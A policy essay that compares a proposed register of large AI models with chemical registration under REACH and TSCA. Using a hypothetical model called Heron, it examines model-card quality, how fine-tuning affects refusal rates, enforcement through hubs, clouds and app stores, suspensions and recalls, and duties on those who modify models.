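REACH was meant to avoid the problem with the American system by making companies supply the evidence. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company may sell a chemical in the EU only after registering it and providing the information needed to use it safely, according to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR, 2018). The amount of information required depends on the tonnage, and the largest producers must submit long and expensive studies of chronic effects.

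BfR and the German Environment Agency (UBA) checked how well companies had complied. They examined 1,814 dossiers, the files companies submit to register, for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. They then looked at another 2,053 for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, describe how the second round worked:

1. The reviewers chose eight kinds of information, including damage to genes, effects on reproduction, toxicity to wildlife and how quickly the substance breaks down.
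2. They checked whether each dossier contained an accepted standard test for each kind, or showed that no test was necessary.
3. They drew a random sample of 500 dossiers. Where a company had used substitute data or argued that it didn't need to test, they checked whether it had followed the formal rules for doing so.

For the larger tonnages, the results come from BfR. All the figures are averages across the eight kinds of information.

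| Tonnage per year | Met the requirements | Fell short | Reviewers could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | About a third | About a third | About a third |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

The averages hide large differences between types of information. In the second round, 46% of dossiers fell short on toxicity to wildlife. Only 9% fell short on reproductive effects, but the reviewers couldn't reach a decision on another 76%.

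About 12% of entries included standard tests of the registered substance. Companies more often relied on read-across, which means predicting a substance's properties from data on a similar one. The reviewers accepted 61% of these attempts. They rejected 17%, usually because the company hadn't justified the comparison or the original study was inadequate, and couldn't decide on the rest.

These results don't show that a quarter of the substances were dangerous, or even that companies should have run more tests. As BfR points out, companies are supposed to avoid unnecessary animal tests by using existing data where they can. But the reviewers mainly checked whether companies had followed the rules for using substitute data and didn't judge the science in depth, so some of the 45% might fail a more thorough review.

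The European Chemicals Agency accepts all complete registration dossiers and later checks the quality of some. The law originally set a target of checking 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. By 2019, about one-third of the dossiers it had checked did not comply with the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019). Member states agreed that September to raise the target to 20%. The deadline was the end of 2023 for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more and is the end of 2027 for those registered at lower tonnages.

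In February 2024 the agency announced that it had checked about 15,000 registrations since 2009, or 21% of the total, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It had checked around 30% of the registrations for substances at 100 tonnes or more. It picks files that seem likely to have gaps, so its results can't be used to estimate how many of the others are sound.

Despite more checking, ECHA's latest report, from June 2026, still lists missing data, poor data and late updates among the main difficulties, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). The requirements can also go out of date. A 2026 background paper from the Council of the EU suggests updating them to cover kinds of hazard that EU labelling law has since added.

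A register of the largest base models would be much easier to check than the REACH register. Companies have submitted more than 90,000 dossiers under REACH, while Kumar and Manning expect no more than about 300 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Officials could read every file instead of one in five, but not if thousands of derivatives also needed full entries.

### What developers write about their models

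Model cards show how developers document their models when the rules leave most of the content up to them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card.

The researchers searched the cards for safety-related words, using categories from American government guidance on AI risk, and found safety information for 376 models, or 75%. This is a generous measure, since a short warning can contain the right words. For example, the search linked 256 models to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but that doesn't mean their developers had tested for them.

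Many safety sections were general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". They often omitted how the developer had tested the model, what had gone wrong and what kinds of prompts had caused it. The medical company couldn't use a warning like that to repeat the test on its own version of Heron. The cards also rarely recorded in a standard way whether a developer had trained on another model's outputs, which makes it hard to tell where a model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from.

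Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a model was downloaded and how much safety-related text its card contained. The developer mattered more. For instance, cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This suggests that user demand won't produce good documentation on its own, at least among the 500 most popular models.

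Legal duties don't seem to have changed the cards much so far. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards, covering models, datasets and applications, for references to the EU's AI Act. Their data run to September 2026, just after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Two people read and classified each match, and found that only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, referred to the Act in a relevant way.

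Of these, 1,012 were model cards, and 94% of them contained what the researchers call compliance or responsibility statements, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some developers asserted that they complied, while others told users that compliance was the users' job. The statements generally concerned who was responsible and gave little idea of how anyone had met the requirements. One developer argued that a model fell outside the rules because the Act set a threshold of 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

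The 0.033% doesn't measure compliance, because a developer can publish everything the Act requires without naming it, or send documents to the authorities privately. Most of the cards probably also belong to small models, datasets and demonstrations that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives a better indication. In it, Mamirov and colleagues compared 100 model cards with the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety.

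### Do a base model's test results apply to its derivatives?

Even if Heron's developer files a complete set of test results, those results may not describe the medical company's version. The comparison with chemicals is misleading on this point.

A solvent's toxicity to fish is a property of its molecules, so a laboratory's test result should also apply to another company's solvent of similar purity. The result remains useful when the solvent goes into paint. If a chemist changes the molecule, the law normally treats the new molecule as a different substance. Impurities and particle size can complicate this, as with the carbon nanotubes, but toxicity usually doesn't change when the solvent is sold to a new buyer.

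A chemical's uses change much more than its toxicity does, so the EPA's exposure estimates could go out of date even when the toxicity data did not.

A safety test of Heron measures how one set of weights responded to one set of questions. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it is more like altering a solvent's molecules than selling the same solvent in a new tin. If Heron refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests and the medical company's version refuses 850, fine-tuning has raised the number answered from 30 to 150. Heron's register entry would still list a refusal rate of 97%.

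Near the end of a model's training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. Further training on something else can partly undo this, even when nobody has any bad intent. In one experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, further training on ordinary instructions raised the share of harmful requests that a small Llama 2 chat model answered in a thoroughly harmful way from 0.3% to about 16%.

Test results can also stop applying even if nobody changes the weights. The bank's instructions might make Heron more or less cautious. If the developer tested Heron with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the results don't apply to the downloaded weights run without it. An entry therefore needs to identify the exact version, the instructions and any filters used in the test.

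Some parts of Heron's entry would still be useful for the medical company's version.

| Information in Heron's entry | How far it applies to the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Size and general design | Usually unchanged |
| Training data | Still correct, but leaves out the hospital records |
| Knowledge of dangerous subjects | A reasonable starting point, though fine-tuning may add to it |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Needs retesting |
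| Results obtained with filters | Apply only if the company keeps the same filters, and may still need retesting |

With read-across, the medical company could use the old results without relying on them completely. It could cite Heron's tests, explain what it had changed, and repeat a sample of the questions. Given 200 harmful requests, a version as cautious as Heron would refuse about 194, give or take two or three. A version that refused only 170 would clearly be less cautious. If it refused 190, it might be slightly less cautious or the difference might be chance, and the company would need to ask more questions to find out.

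The German results suggest that companies often do this badly even when detailed rules exist. A repeated test also covers only the subjects in the original test. If Heron's developer had asked only about weapons and fraud, repeating those questions might not reveal that a fine-tuned version had started giving dangerous medical advice.

### Knowing whom to ask

Supporters of registration could reply that a register doesn't need to contain everything. If it names a responsible person, officials can ask that person for the rest when they need it. The history of TSCA supports this argument more than the missing data would suggest.

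By the time of GAO's 2005 report, the EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 new chemicals, and its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,600, although most notices arrived without test results. Companies withdrew over 1,700 notices, sometimes after the EPA indicated that it was planning restrictions. The agency issued orders on more than 1,300 chemicals and required notice of significant new uses for over 570. The total may overstate the effect of the reviews, since a company might also have withdrawn a notice because few customers wanted the chemical. Still, even notices with little data allowed the EPA and companies to discuss chemicals before they went on sale.

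The EPA also obtained information about older chemicals by asking for it. In 1998 it invited companies to supply basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in large amounts. By 2006, companies had agreed to do so for all but a few hundred of them. The agency's compulsory testing rules had covered far fewer chemicals. The voluntary program was less demanding, because companies could use existing studies or estimates instead of new tests. The EPA also had no way to make the remaining companies take part.

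The argument works best for a base model with an established developer. If a hospital reported that its discharge software was inventing drug doses, officials could look up Heron, call the person named in the entry and ask whether other customers had seen the same fault. They could do this even if the entry contained no test results. An out-of-date entry would be a bigger problem than missing results. The duty in the 2024 proposal to confirm each entry twice a year is therefore more valuable than it looks.

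A register works less well when the person named in the entry doesn't know the answer, as with the hobbyist who merged Nightjar into another model. Even the medical company can describe only its own fine-tuning and has to rely on Heron's developer for everything earlier.

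## Who could stop an unregistered model or derivative from being used?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer within minutes. Nobody can reliably stop people from running a copy they have already downloaded. Cloud providers, model hubs, app stores and business customers can keep such copies out of much ordinary commerce, but only if they know which model it is. Chemicals are easier to inspect because they come from factories and arrive in shipments, yet inspectors still find many unregistered substances.

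### How officials enforce chemical registration

EPA inspectors can enter chemical companies' factories, warehouses and vehicles and go through their production records. In 2012 Dover Chemical agreed to pay $1.4 million to settle the agency's claim that it had made several chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking fluids and plastics, without filing premanufacture notices. The company also stopped making the short-chain versions, which persist in the environment, and agreed to file notices for others. It had made the chemicals at plants in Ohio and Indiana that would have been hard to hide or move.

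American law treats importing a chemical as making it, according to EPA's *Importing and Exporting New Chemicals*. The importer must certify either that the shipment complies with the Toxic Substances Control Act (a positive certification) or that the act, known as TSCA, doesn't apply to it (a negative certification). Customs officers refuse entry to a shipment that has neither. To give a positive certification for a mixture, the importer has to know that every component is on the TSCA Inventory or exempt. Under the import policy in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an importer that gets this wrong may pay a smaller fine, or none, if its files show an honest effort to find out.

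In the EU, national authorities carry out the inspections and coordinate them through a network called the Enforcement Forum. ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025) describes a joint project in which 29 countries made 2,603 checks on imports during 2024. A check at the border works roughly like this:

1. Customs officers hold a shipment that looks doubtful or fits a risk profile, such as a particular product or importer.
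2. The chemicals inspectorate has four working days to ask them to keep holding it.
3. Inspectors look for a valid registration. If they suspect a restricted substance, they may scan the goods with a portable device and send a sample to a laboratory.
4. Customs officers release the goods or keep them out, in which case the importer may have to destroy them or send them back.

Of the 803 substances that needed a registration, 18% were in breach. The rate was 7% for substances imported on their own, compared with one in three for those in mixtures. Inspectors chose their targets, so these figures don't describe imports as a whole. Of the faulty goods of any kind that inspectors caught before release, 88% never entered the market, and another 8% entered only after the importer had fixed the problem.

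In about 80% of the registration checks, inspectors used import records from customs to choose which companies to investigate, rather than checking goods at the border. This approach found breaches 14% of the time, as did joint checks by customs officers and inspectors. Customs officers checking registration on their own found none in 23 attempts. Import records were therefore at least as useful to inspectors as having the goods in front of them.

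Online sales are harder to police. *Enforcement of e-commerce articles* (2026), by Sweden's chemicals regulator, Kemikalieinspektionen, reports tests on 139 toys, electronic goods and other articles. Banned or excessive substances turned up in 72% of articles from drop-shipping stores (which pass each order on to a supplier), 64% of those from marketplaces and 26% of those from ordinary web shops. In an earlier EU project, 78% of the online products checked for restricted chemicals broke the rules, according to ChemistryViews' *Products Sold Online often do not Comply with EU Chemicals Regulations*. Both projects looked at restricted substances, so we can't tell from them how many products contained unregistered ones.

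All the Swedish sellers removed the faulty articles once they knew the results. But Kemikalieinspektionen found that most products already reported to Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous goods, were still on sale in the EU. The Forum's next project will also cover online sales, with inspections in 2028 and a report in 2029, according to CDX's *REACH Enforcement* (2026).

Inspectors can't hold a model at customs like a physical shipment, because it can be sent over the internet. The 35-gigabyte quantised version of Heron downloads in under five minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the sender still has the original. An inspector who obtains a copy can compare its weights with Heron's, but first has to learn that the copy exists.

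### Where someone could refuse a product built on Heron

The five products built on Heron pass through different hands, so no single company could stop them all.

| Product | Heron's developer | Cloud provider | Model hub | App store | Business buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's chatbot | At every call | If Heron's developer rents its servers | No | If the bank puts it in an app | The bank |
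| Fine-tuned medical model | No | If hospitals run it on rented machines | When the company downloads Heron | No | The hospitals |
| Pirate adapter | No | No, if players use their own computers | If the studio uploads it there | If the store sells the game | No |
| Hobbyist's merge | No | If someone runs it on rented machines | At upload and download | No | Any company that adopts it |
| Distilled model | While the start-up collects answers | If the start-up rents machines | If the start-up publishes the weights | If the start-up sells an app | Its corporate customers |

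Heron's developer has the most direct control, but only over its API. It can see who holds each account, what they ask and the model's outputs, and it can close one account or withdraw the model altogether. Since it already needs these tools for billing and dealing with abuse, obeying a suspension would mainly cost it sales. It might notice the start-up sending 200,000 systematic questions, although the start-up could spread them across many accounts.

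A cloud provider that offers a catalogue of ready-to-use models knows which models are in it and can withdraw one. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their catalogues within about ten days of its release in January 2025, and checking it against a register would have added little work. But a customer who rents a bare machine can load any model onto it. The provider sees who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but doesn't normally look at their files. The quantised version of Heron fits on a single high-end chip, so running it looks to the provider like any other small job.

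In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. This would help find new base models but miss most fine-tuning. Scanning every customer's files for unregistered weights would find more, but it would greatly reduce confidentiality and still miss models that hospitals and hobbyists run on their own machines.

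A model hub can see the files, the account that uploaded them and the number of downloads. It can take down a page or block new uploads of a file it recognises. Judging what a model is for is much harder. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call this one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because AI systems can both contain objectionable content and serve as open-ended tools.

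Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had released the model under a licence that allowed copying, so the hubs had no obvious reason to refuse. A law against hosting unregistered models would have given them one, but it wouldn't have affected the copies on people's own computers.

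Derivatives can survive a ban in the same way. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Users organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that many were adapters and that a public search tool made them easy to find. The payment processors had power over Civitai because it needed their services, but that did not stop users from moving the files to another site.

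Some users copy models before anyone orders their removal. The *backups* account on Hugging Face stores other developers' models, including a DeepSeek model with 685 billion parameters. A hub could block exact copies by their hashes and many altered ones by comparing weights, though comparing weights would take more computing and staff.

Hubs may also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had removed models of Xi's singing voice but left up very similar ones of Joe Biden. Chemical regulators have seen in online shopping that a platform can cooperate and still carry bad listings. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* reports that 91% of 35 marketplaces checked in the EU in 2026 had registered with Safety Gate, up from 53% a year earlier, but 42% of nearly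 1,700 product listings lacked required details.

App stores know who supplies an app and can remove it, but they can't easily see which model the app uses on a remote server. They could ask for a registration number, as Huawei's store asks for filing status in China. This would be easy for an honest developer to provide. App store controls have limited effect, though. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app during an inquiry into its handling of personal data. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, the website stayed open, and the weights remained on model hubs.

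Governments can also refuse to buy or use a model themselves. In February 2025 Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. That month the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. A ban on DeepSeek's products doesn't clearly cover a derivative like that. A purchasing contract could require suppliers to name every parent model and let officials inspect the records. This requirement would probably raise prices and reduce the number of bidders, and it wouldn't apply to products that governments didn't buy.

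### Can a business tell whether its model is registered?

Buyer verification would be straightforward for the bank, which buys access to Heron from its developer and so can look up the name and keep a record. It would be harder for the hospital. If the hospital finds no entry for the start-up's distilled model, the model might be unlawful, or it might be too small to need registration. The hospital may not know how much computation or data went into the model, so it can't tell which.

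McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to deal with this by requiring the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model is either registered or demonstrably outside the criteria. These two options resemble the two kinds of certification for chemical imports. If the law required such a statement with every commercial sale, a hospital wouldn't need to estimate the computation itself and could keep the statement as evidence of good faith. The start-up could still lie, and few buyers would be able to tell.

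E-Verify, one of the precedents in the proposal, is an American system that employers use to check a new worker's details against government records. In a 2009 evaluation for the US government, the research company Westat estimated that the system wrongly cleared about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, mainly because they had used someone else's identity. A developer could similarly give customers Heron's registration number while running a different model.

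Web browsers have tried a check similar to the one Hadfield suggests for each API call. When someone visited a website, the browser could check with the issuer of the site's security certificate whether the certificate was still valid. These checks slowed browsing and revealed to the issuer which sites people were visiting. Many browsers loaded the page anyway if they received no answer. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, was receiving about 340 billion of these queries a month before it ended the service in August 2025. It now publishes lists of cancelled certificates and has introduced certificates that last only six days.

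A model register could use short-lived certificates too. If each registered model received one that lasted 24 hours, a bank making 100,000 calls a day could check it once a day instead of on every call. If officials suspended the model, they would refuse to renew the certificate, and the bank's software would stop using the model within a day.

The designers would still have to choose what happens when the register doesn't respond. If the bank's software stops, a fault in the register could shut down chatbots across the country. If the software carries on, anyone who blocks its connection to the register can ignore a suspension. A valid certificate also doesn't prove which model is answering. Hadfield notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has changed a model since it was tested, or which model has received a particular question.

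A company's in-house use of downloaded weights is even harder to stop, because the model runs without contacting anyone. The program that loads the model could check the register, but the company controls that program and can remove the check. Realistically, the company would check the register itself when it downloaded the weights and every month or so afterward, and keep a record for inspectors.

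Software companies have long used audits and tips from employees, sometimes with rewards, to try to find unlicensed copies inside other businesses. The Software Alliance, an industry lobby, estimated in its 2018 survey that 37% of the software on personal computers worldwide was unlicensed, compared with 15% in the United States. The lobby has an interest in making the problem look large, but the gap between the two figures suggests that legal pressure and business habits make a difference even when copying is easy. A hospital with a compliance department and thousands of employees would probably obey a duty to check that the models it uses are registered, while a hobbyist would have much less to fear from ignoring it.

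### What happens when officials suspend Heron?

Suppose testers find that Heron will help people make a dangerous poison, and officials suspend its registration. Over the following week, the suspension would affect the bank very differently from a hospital using the medical company's software.

Heron's developer closes the API at ten. The bank's chatbot stops answering, and customers have to telephone instead. The bank can switch that afternoon if it has already tested a second registered model, but otherwise it may be without a chatbot for weeks.

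The hospital's software doesn't use the API, so it keeps writing discharge summaries. The medical company learns of the suspension when it next checks the register. It then has to find out whether the suspension covers its fine-tuned version and whether that version has the same fault. If so, it writes to its customers. Some hospitals may stop using the software within hours, but others may carry on because they no longer have enough staff to write summaries by hand. If the medical company has gone out of business, the hospital may never hear of the problem.

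The company would need to recall the hospital's product, as manufacturers do with faulty medical devices. It would keep a list of customers, explain the fault to them and supply a replacement, perhaps built on another base model. It could then ask each hospital to confirm that it had deleted the old files. A recall depends on the hospital's cooperation and takes days or weeks, so it is a poor defence against an urgent danger. It also would not reach people who downloaded Heron from a hub, because nobody has a list of their names.

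A fast suspension can cause harm. If many hospitals used Heron through the API, suddenly cutting off access could disrupt patient care more than the fault would. Officials could give existing medical customers a few weeks to switch while blocking new accounts immediately. To do this, they would need to know who those customers were. The developer's billing records would identify customers using the API, but not those running the weights themselves.

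### Foreign models

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and by late 2026 they trailed the best closed models by only months. A register limited to domestic developers would miss models that businesses have good reason to use.

Chemical law makes someone inside the market responsible for registering foreign manufacturers' substances. In the EU's 2024 checks, importers had registered 37% of the substances that needed registration. Another 45% were covered by an "only representative", a person or company in the EU that registers substances for a foreign manufacturer, according to ECHA. Manufacturers appoint representatives because they want European customers, and a Chinese developer that sells API access in Europe would have the same reason to register.

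A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose by refusing to register. If it refuses, a European cloud provider that wants to offer the model could act as the importer and register it instead. But the provider would know little about how the developer trained or tested the model, so it could supply only information from public documents and its own tests. Officials would have to either accept a sparse entry or keep a useful model off the legal market.

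Keeping a model's files out of a country would be much harder than keeping the model off a cloud provider's list. China has banned Hugging Face but has its own hubs, including Alibaba's ModelScope. If an American or European regulator ordered Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, people could still download it from ModelScope or from each other. Stopping them would require blocking foreign websites and file-sharing networks, and one person with a copy could get around the block. Few democracies would accept that much censorship to enforce a register. Market-access rules could therefore stop a bank from building on an unregistered Chinese model much more easily than stop a hobbyist from running it.

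### How much use passes through a few firms?

Supporters of registration can still argue that a register doesn't need to cover every copy. If a few large firms handle most commercial use, controlling those firms would control most of the market.

The markets for language models and cloud computing are concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs. That figure is a year old, and because it is based on paid services, it understates the use of downloaded weights, which are usually free. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at a little over 60% in 2025.

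Downloads are concentrated too. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found in 2024 that 1% of the models on Hugging Face received 99% of the downloads, while more than 70% had none. If that still holds for a hub with 2 million models, checking the 20,000 most popular would be a large job, but it would cover nearly all downloads.

This reply is convincing for accidents. If Heron sometimes invents drug doses, the harm depends largely on how many patients it affects, so fixing the most widely used products would prevent most of it. The reply is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a poison needs only one working copy and would sensibly pick one that nobody else can switch off.

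An effective off-switch might also make the market less concentrated. If a suspension shuts down a bank's chatbot overnight, the bank has a reason to run the next one on its own machines, where a suspension can't interrupt it.

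## Which duties would have to accompany a register?

Registering Heron wouldn't stop anyone from using it or tell the medical company which changes were safe. To affect derivatives, the law would also need a power to restrict registered models, a duty on developers to state how others can safely modify them, and a duty on modifiers to keep to those conditions or report that they haven't. EU chemical law has versions of all three. In the United States, the power to restrict chemicals was so hard to use that asbestos, a known cause of cancer, stayed on sale for decades. The American AI bills of 2026 mostly put duties on the largest developers.

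### Listing and restricting

A register can change behaviour even without further powers. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But registration alone doesn't let officials take a dangerous product off the market, so REACH gives them two separate powers to do that.

A restriction limits or bans particular ways of making, selling or using a substance. Officials have to show that the risk is unacceptable, and anything they don't restrict stays legal. For example, the restriction on bisphenol A bars the sale of till receipts that contain 0.02% or more of it, but doesn't cover plastics.

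Authorisation puts the burden of proof on companies instead:

1. EU officials identify a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer.
2. The European Commission adds the substance to the authorisation list and sets a date after which nobody may use it without permission.
3. A company that wants to continue applies for a particular use. It must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.
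4. The Commission refuses, or gives permission for a limited period.

By 2025, officials had identified about 250 such substances, but only about 60 were on the authorisation list. The authorisation requirement also doesn't cover substances in imported articles. A European factory needs permission to put a listed plasticiser into a cable, but an importer can bring in a finished cable containing the same plasticiser unless a restriction also applies.

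Regulators could use both powers on a base model. They could restrict Heron by barring anyone from offering it to the public without its filter for questions about weapons. They could also require authorisation for any use of Heron in clinical software after a certain date. An AI rule would need to avoid the gap for imports, since a company could otherwise fine-tune Heron abroad and sell access to the result at home.

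Neither power strictly needs a register, as the EU's restriction on microplastics shows. A register mainly helps officials find the companies that a restriction affects.

### How asbestos stayed on sale

Section 6 of TSCA lets the US EPA restrict chemicals already on the market. The agency can ban a substance, limit its uses or quantity, or require warnings, records or safe disposal. Until 2016, it had to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect against the risk.

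In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out nearly all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule. The court accepted that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It objected to how the EPA had justified the ban:

- The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly examining measures in between, such as warning labels or workplace controls.
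- It hadn't adequately studied the dangers of substitutes. Cars with other brake linings might have more accidents, for example.
- Some of the bans cost a great deal for each life saved. By the EPA's own estimate, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life.

The ruling left in place only a ban on new uses and on a few products that had already left the market. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under section 6 before Congress rewrote the section in 2016.

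The objection about cost was reasonable, and a regulator should check that substitutes are safer. The requirement to rule out every milder measure did more damage, because it multiplied the work needed for each ban, and the EPA had to do that work separately for products as different as brakes, pipes and roof coatings.

Since 2016, the EPA has had to issue a rule when it finds an unreasonable risk. In March 2024, the agency finished a new asbestos rule covering chrysotile, the only form still imported into the United States. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the banned uses include filters in chlorine production, sheet gaskets in chemical plants and some vehicle brakes.

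*Deadly Gap in Asbestos Rule* (2026) explains that titanium dioxide plants must protect workers within 180 days and remove their asbestos gaskets within five years. Other chemical plants can keep existing gaskets until they wear out, possibly for decades, without giving workers the same protections. The United Steelworkers union is challenging that difference in court, while industry groups argue that the rule goes too far.

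In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the case so that it could reconsider parts of the asbestos rule, which it thought might take two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025). It soon dropped the plan. The appeals court that had overturned the first ban heard the case on 1 June 2026. The judges appeared ready to side with the EPA and asked only whether the challengers had the right to sue, Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. The rule was in force by then, and some companies had already adapted to it. In May an industry coalition had dropped its challenge to one requirement because its members were complying with it.

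Officials who wanted to suspend Heron could face the problem the EPA had in 1991. If they first had to prove that a warning, a better filter or a limit on customers would fail, they might need months of tests while people kept using the model. But if suspending a model were too easy, officials could shut down a hospital's software over a minor fault. One compromise would allow a suspension of a few weeks on moderate evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend it.

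### What REACH asks of downstream users

REACH also puts duties on companies that use a chemical without making or importing it. For many hazardous substances, the supplier has to describe the conditions under which each use is safe. The user must then follow those conditions or take responsibility for departing from them.

Suppose a supplier considers a solvent safe for four hours of work a day with ventilation that removes 90% of the vapour. A factory wants its staff to work for eight hours but has ventilation that removes 95%. If exposure depends only on time and the share of vapour left in the air, the two are equal:

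4 hours × 10% = 8 hours × 5% = 0.4

The factory can treat its use as covered if the supplier allows this kind of calculation. If the factory's exposure were higher, it could ask the supplier to assess the use, change its own process, or switch to another supplier or substance. Otherwise it would have to write its own safety assessment and send the European Chemicals Agency a short report identifying itself, its supplier, the substance's registration number and the use. A company using less than a tonne a year can normally skip the assessment, but it still has to report that it is relying on the exemption.

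A supplier may refuse to support a use it considers unsafe, but it must give its reasons in writing to the customer and the agency.

### The same duty for someone who fine-tunes a model

Heron's developer could publish similar conditions in its register entry. It might allow fine-tuning on ordinary professional documents, provided that the new version keeps Heron's output filter and still refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The medical company would then:

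1. Compare its plans with the conditions before it starts.
2. Fine-tune Heron and run the test.
3. Keep the results and file nothing if the new version meets the conditions.
4. Otherwise fix the model, ask Heron's developer to approve the change, or assess the risks itself and report to the register.

Suppose the filter blocks discharge summaries that mention overdoses, so the company wants to remove it. Heron's developer might agree after seeing how hospitals use the software. If the developer refuses, the company can test the unfiltered version, allow only hospital staff to use it and explain these steps in its report.

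This design would require much less paperwork than a full entry for every derivative. It would also catch some accidental damage, because the company would have to run the test even if it had no reason to expect a problem. A hobbyist with fewer than a certain number of users could send only the short report, as a company using less than a tonne of a chemical can.

The comparison with solvents is limited because the factory can calculate whether better ventilation makes up for a longer working day, but nobody has a formula for how much extra safety training makes up for a removed filter. Heron's developer might set very narrow conditions to avoid blame, or very broad ones to attract customers, so officials would need the power to change them. The start-up's distilled model would need a separate rule because it isn't a modified copy of Heron.

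### Duties upstream or downstream?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines who should be responsible for modifications. One option is to make the upstream developer limit what others can do with its model. The law could require Heron's developer to test how modifications might make Heron more dangerous, monitor how customers fine-tune it, and refuse access to people with a record of harmful changes.

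The EU already has a similar requirement for chemicals that can be used in explosives. Sellers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Hadfield's buyer verification works the other way, with the buyer checking the seller.

The best argument for placing duties on base-model developers is that they are a few companies with the money and staff to comply, and many already monitor their customers. But a regulator with no power over those who modify the models couldn't act directly against a harmful derivative. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was barred from doing, or protect itself by forbidding useful changes. Many of the proposed duties would be impractical for open-weight models.

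Upstream developers also can't predict everything others will achieve with their models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite a study of techniques for improving models after their main training, such as teaching them to use a web browser. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

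The alternative is to regulate modifiers directly. The paper suggests doing so only if the original model is already regulated and at least one of these is true:

- the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards;
- the modifier has another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks.

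The modifier would then have to register and describe the original model, the changes and the intended use. It would also have to show either that the changes hadn't made the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

Using a large amount of compute could also be a reason for concern. The paper gives 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model as a possible starting point. If that threshold were 10^26 operations, 10% would be 10^25, or about 240,000 times as much as the medical company used.

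This proposal would cover the medical company if Heron were regulated and the company deliberately removed the filter, but probably not if fine-tuning made the model less cautious by accident.

The paper recommends starting with voluntary guidance and upstream duties, then adding direct duties if serious harm from modified models continues. It found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, although it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm. Waiting makes sense for ordinary products, where officials can correct a mistake later, but it is riskier for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies once they are released.

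### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI companies as organisations. Their example rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

AI companies can be compared to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company's security, staff and testing can similarly affect every model it runs. A rule about individual models would not cover the theft of a secret training method, for example.

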